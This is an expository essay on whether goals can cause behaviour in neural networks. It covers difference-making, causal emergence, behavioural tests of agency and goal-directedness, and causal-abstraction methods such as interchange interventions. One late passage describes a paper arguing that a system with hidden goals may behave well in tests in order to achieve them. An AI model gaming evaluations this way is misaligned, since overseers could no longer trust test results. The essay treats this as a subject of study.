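Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have cured him. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would also have cured him.

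List and Menzies then take a mental state, the neural state that realises it on some occasion, and a piece of behaviour, and prove when each state makes the difference to the behaviour. If the mental state makes the difference, the neural state fails to do so if and only if the behaviour would still have occurred in some of the closest situations where something else realised the same mental state. They call a causal relation of this kind *realization-insensitive*. In these cases the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which is the reverse of what Kim had in mind. In other systems the lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one. If a trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at scarlet, for example, then scarlet, rather than red, would make the difference. In still other systems both levels make the difference. Whether the exclusion principle holds therefore depends on the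 system, and we cannot settle it by thinking about the word "cause".

Their main example comes from Richard Andersen's neuroscience laboratory at Caltech, which recorded from neurons that encode where a monkey intends to reach. A program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets the monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The recordings were average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing have the same average. If the neurons had fired in a slightly different order at the same rates, the monkey would presumably have reached for the same target. In that case, the monkey's intention made the difference to where it reached, rather than the exact sequence. This remains an assumption, because predicting a reach from firing rates does not show what a different sequence would have done.

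An engineer can do better with the maze network by changing the activations slightly, keeping the cheese pattern recognisable, and seeing where the marker goes. If the marker still turns left, the turn did not depend on the exact activations. If tiny changes send it elsewhere, the exact activations made the difference, and the goal may not have.

Taken literally, the first of these results would mean that the exact activations do not cause the turn, even though she redirects the marker by overwriting them. This odd implication comes from using a variable with only two values, "exactly this pattern" and "any other". List and Menzies use only such variables, for simplicity. By Woodward's definition, a variable with a separate value for every pattern is a cause of the turn, just as a variable that lists every colour is causally relevant to the pecking in McDonald's treatment of the pigeon. So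 the goal and the activations can both be causes.

Much also depends on which situations count as "relevantly similar". List and Menzies assume that if the chip had not been its particular shade, it would have been another shade of red. If the only alternative is cyan, as in Franklin-Hall's variable, the particular shade passes both conditions too. The engineer faces the same choice. If she removes the exact pattern by setting all those activations to zero, the cheese pattern disappears as well, the marker no longer turns left, and the exact pattern seems to make the difference. List and Menzies accept that the standard of similarity varies with context, but they suggest that scientists usually expect a higher-level cause to keep working when its physical details vary. That is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to prefer the small changes over zeroing the activations.

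Kim's reply to all arguments of this type was that he meant *production* by causation, a relation in which one thing generates another, and which he considered stronger than making a difference. List and Menzies object that he never explains what production is, and that it can't just be sufficiency. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to become pregnant, but the pill isn't the cause. Kim could agree about the pill and still insist that production is something more than sufficiency and too basic to define.

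### Changing a goal while holding everything else fixed

Eronen counts a belief as a cause if changing it changes behaviour, and the experiment with the pickpocket's hat suggests that it does. He allows that the neurons may be causes as well, so he doesn't have to choose between the two levels.

Eronen admits that his position is no longer quite Dennett's theory, and suggests calling it the "interventionist stance". Dennett had treated beliefs as abstract objects and attributions of belief as a way of describing behaviour, which is hard to combine with the claim that beliefs cause the behaviour. Unlike Dennett, Eronen also requires a state to be *robust*, meaning that people can detect it in several independent ways. He compares beliefs to the North Atlantic Oscillation, a fluctuation in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores. Nobody could trace it through the movements of air molecules,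 but it appears in many separate measurements and climate models. He doubts that a chess computer's "beliefs" would be more than slightly robust. A goal that an engineer could find both in a network's moves and in its activations would be somewhat more robust.

Baumgartner raises the most serious objection to this approach. Woodward's original definition of an intervention requires changing a mental state while holding its physical basis fixed, which nobody can do. If a causal model includes both the goal and the activations, the goal can't change unless the activations do. So nothing counts as an intervention on the goal, and the goal causes nothing.

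Woodward responded in 2015 by amending the definition. We still hold other variables fixed, except those tied to the supposed cause or effect by supervenience, definition or composition, so an intervention on the goal may change the activations that realise it. Scientists need this exception anyway, even though it looks invented to rescue mental causes. For example, a newspaper's editorial policy can affect how people vote, and no one would insist on testing this by changing the policy while keeping everything the editors say and write the same. Likewise, if it is impossible in principle to change a goal without changing the activations that realise it, that doesn't show that the goal causes nothing.

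Baumgartner had already argued in a 2013 paper that an amendment of this kind makes it too easy for something to count as a cause. Under the amendment, any change to the goal comes with a change in the activations, and the activations move the marker, so the goal counts as a cause whether or not it has any effect of its own. No experiment could distinguish a goal that has such an effect from one that merely accompanies the activations, so mental causation would be true by stipulation.

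Eronen replies that this seems plausible only because the standard diagram has a single physical variable under the mental one. A real goal would depend on many physical variables, in many combinations. For example, suppose that three units in a network are each on or off, that the goal is the cheese if at least two are on and the water otherwise, and that the marker turns left whenever at least two are on. Switching one unit changes the turn only if exactly one of the other two is on, which is the case in two of their four possible settings. Changing the goal changes the turn every time, whichever units the engineer switches to do it.

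Suppose the engineer connects a lamp to the first unit alone. The lamp then changes if she changes the goal by switching the first unit, but not if she does it by switching the second. Under the amended definition, the goal is a cause of the lamp, because *some* way of changing the goal changes the lamp. Baumgartner is right that this is too broad. But the effect on the lamp depends on how she changes the goal, which was also the problem with the variable that included a street lamp in Lisbon. Under the two conditions for making a difference, the goal makes the difference to the turn and the first unit makes the difference to the lamp, which is the sensible answer in both cases.

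In this example, the goal matches the turn because both follow the same majority rule. In a trained network, researchers would have to find out whether any variable is related to behaviour this neatly, and they might find that none is. Eronen concedes that once we know everything about how the variables depend on one another, no further experiment could confirm or refute mental causation, but he denies that we could know all of that without experiments.

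### Measuring the strength of a level

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his co-authors proposed a way to calculate which level of description has the stronger causal relationships. They named the theory *causal emergence*. It uses a quantity called *effective information*, which we find by putting a system into each of its states equally often and measuring how much, in bits, its next state reveals about the state we put it in:

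effective information = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the current state).

H is uncertainty in bits, so it equals log₂ n when n states are equally likely. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, also writes effective information as (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n. Determinism is 1 if every state fixes the next one and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 if the next states are spread evenly over all n states and 1 if every state leads to the same one.

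Take a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, including its current one, with probability 1/3 each. From the fourth, it always stays put. If we start it in each state with probability 1/4, all four states are equally likely to come next, so the entropy H(next state) is 2 bits. Three times out of four, knowing the current state still leaves three equally likely next states, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × log₂ 3, or 1.19 bits. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

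We can group the first three states into one, called A, and call the fourth B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If we start in A half the time and in B the other half, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing the current state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, so by this measure the coarser description has the stronger causal relationships.

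A network's arithmetic has no randomness of this kind, but the example doesn't need any. If the first three states all led to the first one, the figures would again be 0.81 and 1. Networks merge many states this way, for instance wherever they replace all negative sums with zero.

Critics objected to the assumption that we should try all states equally often. Starting in A half of the time means starting in each of its three members a sixth of the time, whereas the calculation for the detailed level used a quarter. We can calculate all four combinations:

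| How often each state is tried | Detailed level | Grouped level |
|---|---|---|
| The four states equally (so A 3/4, B 1/4) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A and B equally (so 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the original comparison, 0.81 comes from the first row and 1 from the second. Within each row, the two levels have the same value. The gain therefore comes from trying the states in different proportions at the two levels, not from anything the system does.

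Hoel still recommends equal proportions at each level. Nobody who studies how a switch controls a light bulb weights the switch's positions by the number of atoms in them. But he agrees that a theory of emergence should not depend on this assumption, and his revised version drops the factor log₂ n and compares determinism minus degeneracy. In the example, this difference rises from 0.41 to 1. It still rises, from 0.41 to 0.81, if we use the proportions in the first row at both levels.

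So the revised theory does answer the objection, but the grouped description's higher score doesn't mean it has more influence. With the same proportions, both levels carry 0.81 bits. The score divides this by the most that each level could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two, so the grouped description scores higher only because it uses a larger share of its capacity.

Hoel also gives a version without logarithms, based on how sufficient and necessary causes are for their effects. Average sufficiency in the example rises from 0.5 to 1, partly because the effect has become vaguer, since "the system will be somewhere in A" is easier to guarantee than "the system will be in state 2". If we ask about the same effect at both levels, each of the three states is already fully sufficient for staying in A. The group adds necessity, which is the same advantage that red has over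 scarlet. The system would still have ended up in A if it had started in either of the other two states in A, but not if it had started outside A.

In the original version of the theory, the level with the most effective information excluded the others, even the detailed level it depended on. Hoel now finds that result counterintuitive, so his revision gives each level a share. In the example, the detailed level has 0.41 and the grouping adds 0.59.

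*Emergence* (2025), a survey covering several sciences, notes that Hoel's theory also needs a strategy for grouping states in advance. The revised version needs someone to choose a sequence of groupings, from finest to coarsest. For small systems, a computer can try every grouping and keep the best, but the number of groupings grows quickly, from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten. Even if each of the 32,768 activations at that one point in the maze network could only be on or off, there would be 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible states, so researchers would have to guess a grouping, such as "cheese" and "water", and then test it.

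### How much each reply has to assume

If "cause" means what Woodward means by it, the exclusion argument fails, because it can be true both that changing the goal changes the turn and that changing the activations does. This reply requires his amendment about supervenience, which is reasonable, and a variable for the goal that someone can change in a clear way, but it doesn't require any view about which level is best.

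Kim's argument still holds for anyone who thinks causation is production. But production presumably happens among the charges in the chip or somewhere below them, so neither the activations nor the goal would have a causal role. That would be a reason to distrust the description of the network in terms of activations as much as the one in terms of goals.

The stronger claim is that the goal, *rather than* the activations, caused the turn. Yablo, List and Menzies, and the original theory of causal emergence all support such claims, but they also require us to specify either the pattern's alternatives or which states to try and how often, and the verdict can depend on what we choose. An engineer with the full arithmetic could also answer every question about what would have happened that we can answer by citing the goal, and many others.

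That is a good reason to settle for the weaker claim that the goal and the activations are both causes. Even this claim shows only that a goal could be a cause of the turn. The engineer still has to find a grouping of the activations that behaves like a goal.

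## Tests that identify agents from behaviour and adaptation

An engineer would do well to check whether a network behaves as if it had a goal before searching thousands of activations for one. Researchers have proposed several tests for this, most of them attempts to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a measurement.

### The rock and the mouse

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water effectively, but nobody would say that it is trying to. It would be the same size even if the pipe were wider, whereas the firm would charge a different price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive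 to price.

To test for this, they separate ordinary variables, which describe what happens on one occasion, from *mechanisms*, the rules that govern those variables. For example, an experimenter might run a mouse through the same trial many times. If she pushes the mouse to the left during one trial, she changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to prepare. If she makes the floor more slippery in every trial, she changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn to allow for it.

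In their main example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

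and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will go right, but so will a clockwork mouse that can only go right. To tell them apart, the experimenter changes a mechanism and gives the mouse time to learn.

| Mechanism | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
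| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left after either change, while the clockwork mouse will carry on to the right.

The mouse's choice now depends on both the rule for its position (the ice) and the rule for the cheese. To test whether the mouse values being on a particular side for its own sake, the experimenter disconnects the cheese from the mouse's position, for example by handing it out at random. If the mouse wanted to be on that side only in order to eat, it will stop adjusting to changes in the ice. The cheese affects nothing else in this model, so it can't be a means to another end there, which is why Google DeepMind (2022) describes the link from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's as *terminal*. Finally, the experimenter can make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up, and the mouse should then ignore changes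 in where the cheese is. The procedure labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese a utility, meaning what the decision is for, and gives the mouse's position neither label.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and utilities if five assumptions hold. One assumption is that every agent does what is best for it after every change to the mechanisms. A mouse that learned slowly could violate this assumption. It might fail to switch sides even though it wanted the cheese, and the procedure would then fail to identify the mouse as an agent. The proof assumes that the world contains perfect optimisers and shows that experiments could identify them.

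### Agents that include their makers

Suppose someone rewires the maze program so that "left" moves the marker right and "right" moves it left. The maze network's weights are frozen, so it still chooses left when the cheese is on the left, and the marker moves away from the cheese. By this definition the network is not an agent, although it is a controller in Dennett's sense. If the engineers resume training with the new controls, the training program will adjust the weights until the marker reaches the cheese again, so the network and its training process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about policies trained by reinforcement learning in general, and about thermostats. A thermostat will not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known about the change.

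They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. For example, engineers worried that a content recommender might push users towards more extreme views, which are easier to predict, so they proposed rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for actual clicks. But if they build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and training will then produce a different policy. The system and its training together still adapt to the way the system influences people, which someone who examined only the finished recommender could miss.

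However, many things count as agents if their creator is included. In *discovering agents*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. By that standard, even the rock belongs to an agent if a plumber chose it, since he would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe. The co-author hoped to define "proper agents", which adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them, and gave humans as an example.

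Language models may be an example too, even with frozen weights. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because we would usually adapt if someone told us that our actions now had different consequences. They point out that telling us is easy, and it is also easy to tell a language model. If a user mentions that the "save" command now deletes the file, and the model stops using it, the model has adapted without any training. Whether to call this adaptation when the model's underlying rule is still fixed is only the dispute over the word "adaptive" that Abel and colleagues described.

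The choice of variables also affects the result. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of her model, the procedure will label the mouse's position a utility, as though the mouse liked being on one side. If she leaves out a decision, it may label that decision's effects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the variables chosen. The number of agents also depends on them. In one common training setup, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model of this setup contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and Kenton and colleagues accept both. But they consider it an error that their procedure merges a human and a robot who share a goal into one agent. In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, they added to their summary that the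 procedure works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Roman Leventov, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, objected that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it or observe it separately from the variable it governs. His warning is fair where no experiment is possible, but in the mouse's case, once the variables are fixed, anyone can put down more ice and see whether the mouse changes sides.

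### How much a goal helps with prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no answer with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses uniformly at random. The paper also drops the separate mechanism variables, because the same system can be drawn with or without them and the earlier procedure finds an agent only when they are included.

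They represent the goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A perfect agent would always take the option with the highest expected utility, but real systems make mistakes, so they consider a separate prediction for every level of success. Each prediction achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal and how well the system pursues it. For a single choice, the predicted probability of an option is proportional to

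exp(β × expected utility of the option).

When β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. We pick the β that predicts the system best and calculate

score = average ln(predicted probability of the option it chose) − ln(1 / number of options).

If the system makes several choices in a row, we add up the scores for each.

Suppose a system has two options and picks the rewarded one 90 per cent of the time. If the utility is 1 for the reward and −1 otherwise, the best β is ln 3, which gives the rewarded option a predicted probability of 0.9. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.693 for random choice. The score is the difference, ln 2 − 0.325, or about 0.37 *nats* (units of information like bits, but with natural logarithms). In MacDermott and colleagues'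 example, a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

A loaded coin can do equally well. Suppose that it lands heads 90 per cent of the time and that we call heads the rewarded side. The coin "picks" the reward 90 per cent of the time and scores 0.37. The difference appears only if we sometimes move the reward to tails:

| Share of trials with the reward on heads | Score of the coin | Score of a system that follows the reward 90% of the time |
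|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.37 |

In the second row, the coin lands on the rewarded side in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of trials, so it still looks slightly goal-directed. In the last row it does so half the time, and assuming that it pursues the reward no longer helps us predict how it will land. This problem does not arise for MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, because the cheese is equally likely to be on either side.

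The score also improves on bare predictive success because, as MacDermott and colleagues prove, it is always zero for a goal that the system cannot affect. The barometer's needle therefore scores zero for the goal of bringing on a storm. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always gets it. They accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and they suggest adding a minus sign if the difference matters.

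Even when the reward moves about, we could credit the coin with a different goal, landing heads, and it would score 0.37 again. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, any system without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, much as McGregor and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect. Their remedy is to define goals only by outcomes, such as whether the mouse eats, and leave out the system's own actions. They add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. Under this remedy, the tester has to decide which outcomes could be goals, and a system that pursues something she did not think of may get a low score.

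One of their experiments shows that the goal used in training need not be the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. In a small grid world, the agent had to reach a target while avoiding a cliff, with wind that sometimes pushed it towards the edge. The researchers enlarged the target from one square to four and, at each size, took a policy that was optimal for the reward. The policy's score for the reward they had written fell from 37.8 nats to 18.9. When a neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so "reach those squares" predicted its behaviour better than "reach any of the target squares". This does not show that the policy contained the narrower goal, but an engineer who assumed that its goal was the reward would have missed this regularity in its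 behaviour.

### Do language models try hard?

A low score on a test like this may mean only that a system is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choice) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choice).

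Researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a simulated set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, so it needed to average several. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors there to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the first task. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulated towers average 17 centimetres and the model's actual towers average 16, its score is 0.5, because it achieved half the possible improvement over random picking.

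Each model attempted each task and subtask 30 times with each number of blocks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all it had to do, but was no better than the others when it also had to work out the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than it was capable of building.

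The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in much the same order on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. This is reasonable evidence, although all the tasks involved stacking blocks. The results are also a poor guide to the models of 2026. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies.

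A model may score low because it is pursuing a different goal. If its developers trained it to keep its answers short, for example, it may be pursuing that goal very effectively when it stops measuring early. Everitt and colleagues say they measured only how strongly models pursued the goal in the prompt. Whoever writes the prompt chooses that goal, and the same behaviour could look diligent if they chose a different one.

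### Preferences that fit together

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, without giving the models a goal. The outcomes came from a set of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and fitted the answers with a utility function that gave each outcome an average value and some random variation.

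Preferences among three outcomes form a cycle when someone prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Answering every question by tossing a coin would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in under 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

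Consistent choices are weaker evidence of values than this suggests. A program that looks up which of two cities has more inhabitants never produces a cycle, but it doesn't want anything. Any system that ranks options by a single number will be consistent, whether the number stands for what it wants or for what people usually say. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another more closely, and they suspect this is because their training data overlap. We would expect the same if the models were reproducing opinions common in those data. The open questions are a better test, because a goal ought to affect more than answers to "A or B", but naming a painting in an answer is still much weaker evidence of a goal than acting to save it.

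Their most striking figure also needs care. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody offered the model that trade as such. The researchers fitted a curve for each country,

utility of N lives = a × ln N + b,

and calculated how many lives of one kind have the same utility as a given number of the other. If two countries have the same a, a tenfold exchange rate means that their values of b differ by 2.3 × a. So a model that pays little attention to the number of lives, and therefore has a small a, will appear to trade lives at an extreme rate even if it only slightly prefers one country. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly. They take the pattern of choices to be more revealing than the denial, but both are things the model writes in reply to a question, and it takes a further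 argument to show that one of them reflects its values and the other does not.

Their attempt to change the preferences gives better evidence for a causal unit. They trained a model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens, and found that its political bias also fell in scenarios outside the training. If changing some answers changes others in a sensible direction, the answers probably depend on something shared inside the model. But training adjusts many weights at once, so this is not a clean intervention on one variable. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) has since applied the method to preferences about education, and describes the question of whether AI systems have values as still under debate.

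### Conditions that nobody has observed

Suppose a system does well on all these tests. People who argue that AI is dangerous often predict that such a system will one day do something harmful that it has never done before, because the harm serves its goal. But if having a goal means only that we have reliably predicted the system's behaviour by taking the intentional stance, we can ask why the stance should keep working in the new situation, since none of the situations in which it has worked so far included the harm.

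Suppose a lamp lights up over the cheese in every trial, and the mouse goes to that side 90 per cent of the time. "It wants the cheese" and "it wants to be near the lamp" both score 0.37, and another million trials will not separate them. If the experimenter then places the lamp at random, one of the scores will drop to zero, but she cannot predict which from the earlier trials. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score applies only to the conditions in which it was measured, and they suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from ones that happened to fit. Such interventions do help, but only with alternatives that the experimenter has thought of. A mouse that still goes to the cheese when the lamp is elsewhere may be following the smell of the box the cheese came in.

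A defender of the intentional stance can reply that we should attribute a goal only if the attribution also predicts behaviour in new conditions. This is a sensible demand, and we rely on something like it with people. We expect a friend who likes cheese to like it in a foreign city too, because we know a great deal about how people's tastes carry over from one place to another. With a new kind of system, attributing a goal does not by itself give us reason to expect the goal to carry over. We would need some other reason, such as knowledge of the system's internal workings, of what its training tends to produce, or of how similar systems have behaved when their circumstances changed.

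Behavioural tests are even harder to interpret if the system can tell what its testers want to see. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success in such tests is becoming a weaker sign that a system has the goals we intended, because a system with other goals may behave well in order to achieve them. The intended goal and the other goal then predict the same helpful answers for as long as being helpful serves both. The paper also considers the present evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems limited and often anecdotal. It examines the models' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

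## When a goal description fits a network's internals, and when the fit is empty

An engineer studying a network's internals needs a way to tell whether a simple description of them is true. The strictest standard in current use is *causal abstraction*, a relation in which interventions on a simple model have effects that match those of corresponding interventions on a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes this relation as a foundation for research on network internals, to exclude "just-so" stories that sound plausible but are unconnected to how the network works.

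For the maze network, the simple model might consist of the variable G (cheese or water) and a rule that the marker takes the next step on the shortest route to G. For this model to fit, the marker must go where the rule implies when the engineer overwrites the activations that supposedly hold G, no matter how she overwrites them.

The variable that included a street lamp in Lisbon failed this last requirement. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* gives the example of total cholesterol, which also fails if it is the sum of LDL and HDL, two substances with opposite effects on heart disease. Treating them as separate variables solves the problem.

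### Swapping a number between two runs

The usual test is easiest to follow on a small network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, an example from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). We know that the network's answers are right and want to know how it gets them. One hypothesis is that it adds x and y, keeps z separately, and then adds the two. With the inputs from Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the test goes as follows:

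1. Work through the supposed method on 1, 3 and 5. The partial sum is 4 and the answer is 9.
2. Work through it on 4, 5 and 6. The partial sum is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Go back to the first calculation, replace the partial sum 4 with 9, and finish it. The answer is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Do the same to the network. Run it on both inputs, copy the activations that supposedly hold the partial sum from the second run into the first, and let it finish. The hypothesis predicts an output of 14.

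Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. The network would give quite different outputs if the copied activations held something else:

| What the copied activations hold | Output after copying |
|---|---|
| x + y | 14 |
| x + z | 13 |
| y + z | 12 |
| x alone | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

One pair of inputs cannot distinguish "y + z" from "x alone", so researchers repeat the test on many pairs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the network's output matches the simple model's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all the interventions have the same effect in the network as in the simple model. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a real language model, GPT-2 small, to test hypotheses much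 like those in the table.

### Variables spread over many neurons

So far, the partial sum has had its own activations. Training rarely produces anything so tidy. Suppose that the adding network has two units in its middle layer, with these activations:

first unit = 2(x + y) − z, second unit = (x + y) + 2z,

and that its output is (first + 3 × second) / 5. This always equals x + y + z. On 1, 3 and 5 the units have the values 3 and 14, and on 4, 5 and 6 they have the values 12 and 21. Copying the first unit from the second run into the first gives 10.8, and copying the second unit gives 13.2. Neither is 14, so it looks as though the network does not store x + y.

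However, the network does contain the partial sum x + y, spread over both units. To see this, we can plot the two activations as a point on graph paper and draw new axes at an angle to the old ones. One new axis goes two squares across for every square up, and the other is at right angles to it. A point's position on the first new axis depends only on x + y, since (2 × first + second) / 5 = x + y, and its position on the other depends only on z. If we change x + y from 4 to 9 on the new axis and leave z at 5, the units take the values 13 and 19, and the output is (13 + 57) / 5 = 14, the sum of 9 and 5.

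*Distributed alignment search* looks for such axes automatically in layers with hundreds or thousands of units. It starts from an arbitrary rotation of the axes, performs interchange interventions along the new axes, and measures how far the network's outputs are from those the algorithm predicts. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes how researchers then score the final rotation on pairs of inputs that the search did not use. In the original version, researchers also had to try different numbers of axes for each variable, but a later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number along with the rotation.

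The method had an early success with a task from psychology. Someone sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The obvious procedure is to check each pair and then compare the results. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount that researchers could not match this procedure to individual neurons in a network that had learned the task, but could match it after a rotation.

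Even a perfect alignment score may miss a finer description of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the search, reports perfect alignments for two variables, one for whether two things are equal and one for whether one word implies another, as "puppy" implies "dog". On closer inspection, the implication variable had the right effects but broke down into parts that recorded which words were present. The equality variable did not break down in this way.

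### Any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is a very simple map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be simple, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be as complicated as we like. They proved that any network then fits any algorithm that gives the right answers, on five assumptions:

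- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues think that real networks come close to meeting most of these, though they accept that the second and third can fail.

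The adding network helps show why the result holds. If x, y and z are whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs, and each produces its own pattern of activations. The map can list the patterns and assign a partial sum to each. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination, such as a partial sum of 9 and a third number of 5, back into activations. Whoever writes the list can choose any activations that make the network output 14. Every swap then gives the predicted output, but the same would be true of a list written for the rival hypothesis that the network adds y and z first.

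Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could learn such maps in practice. They used reversible neural networks as maps and tried them on untrained networks with random weights. On the task with two pairs, the most complex map reached an accuracy of over 80 per cent, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The supposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks a name accordingly. In untrained models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, the map fitted this algorithm with 100 per cent accuracy. The two smallest models cannot do the task even after full training.

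These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiment covers a case that the proof does not. An untrained model has no method for choosing between Juana and Kristi. Training rewarded the map for producing the right name, and the map evidently learned to do the task itself, using the model's activations as a record of the sentence.

With rotations, the fit on the task with two pairs was good in the early layers and much worse in the third, which suggested where the network does its checking. Complex maps removed this evidence, because they fit nearly perfectly in all three layers. No map scored much above 50 per cent for one algorithm, which copies the first item and then works out the answer in a single step. Further tests suggested that the information was there but the maps were too small to extract it, so this exception does not count against the theorem.

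### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

Limiting the map's complexity excludes lists and mapping networks, but even the simplest maps can give misleading results. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that an edit along a well-chosen direction can change the output by activating a "dormant" pathway that the network was not using.

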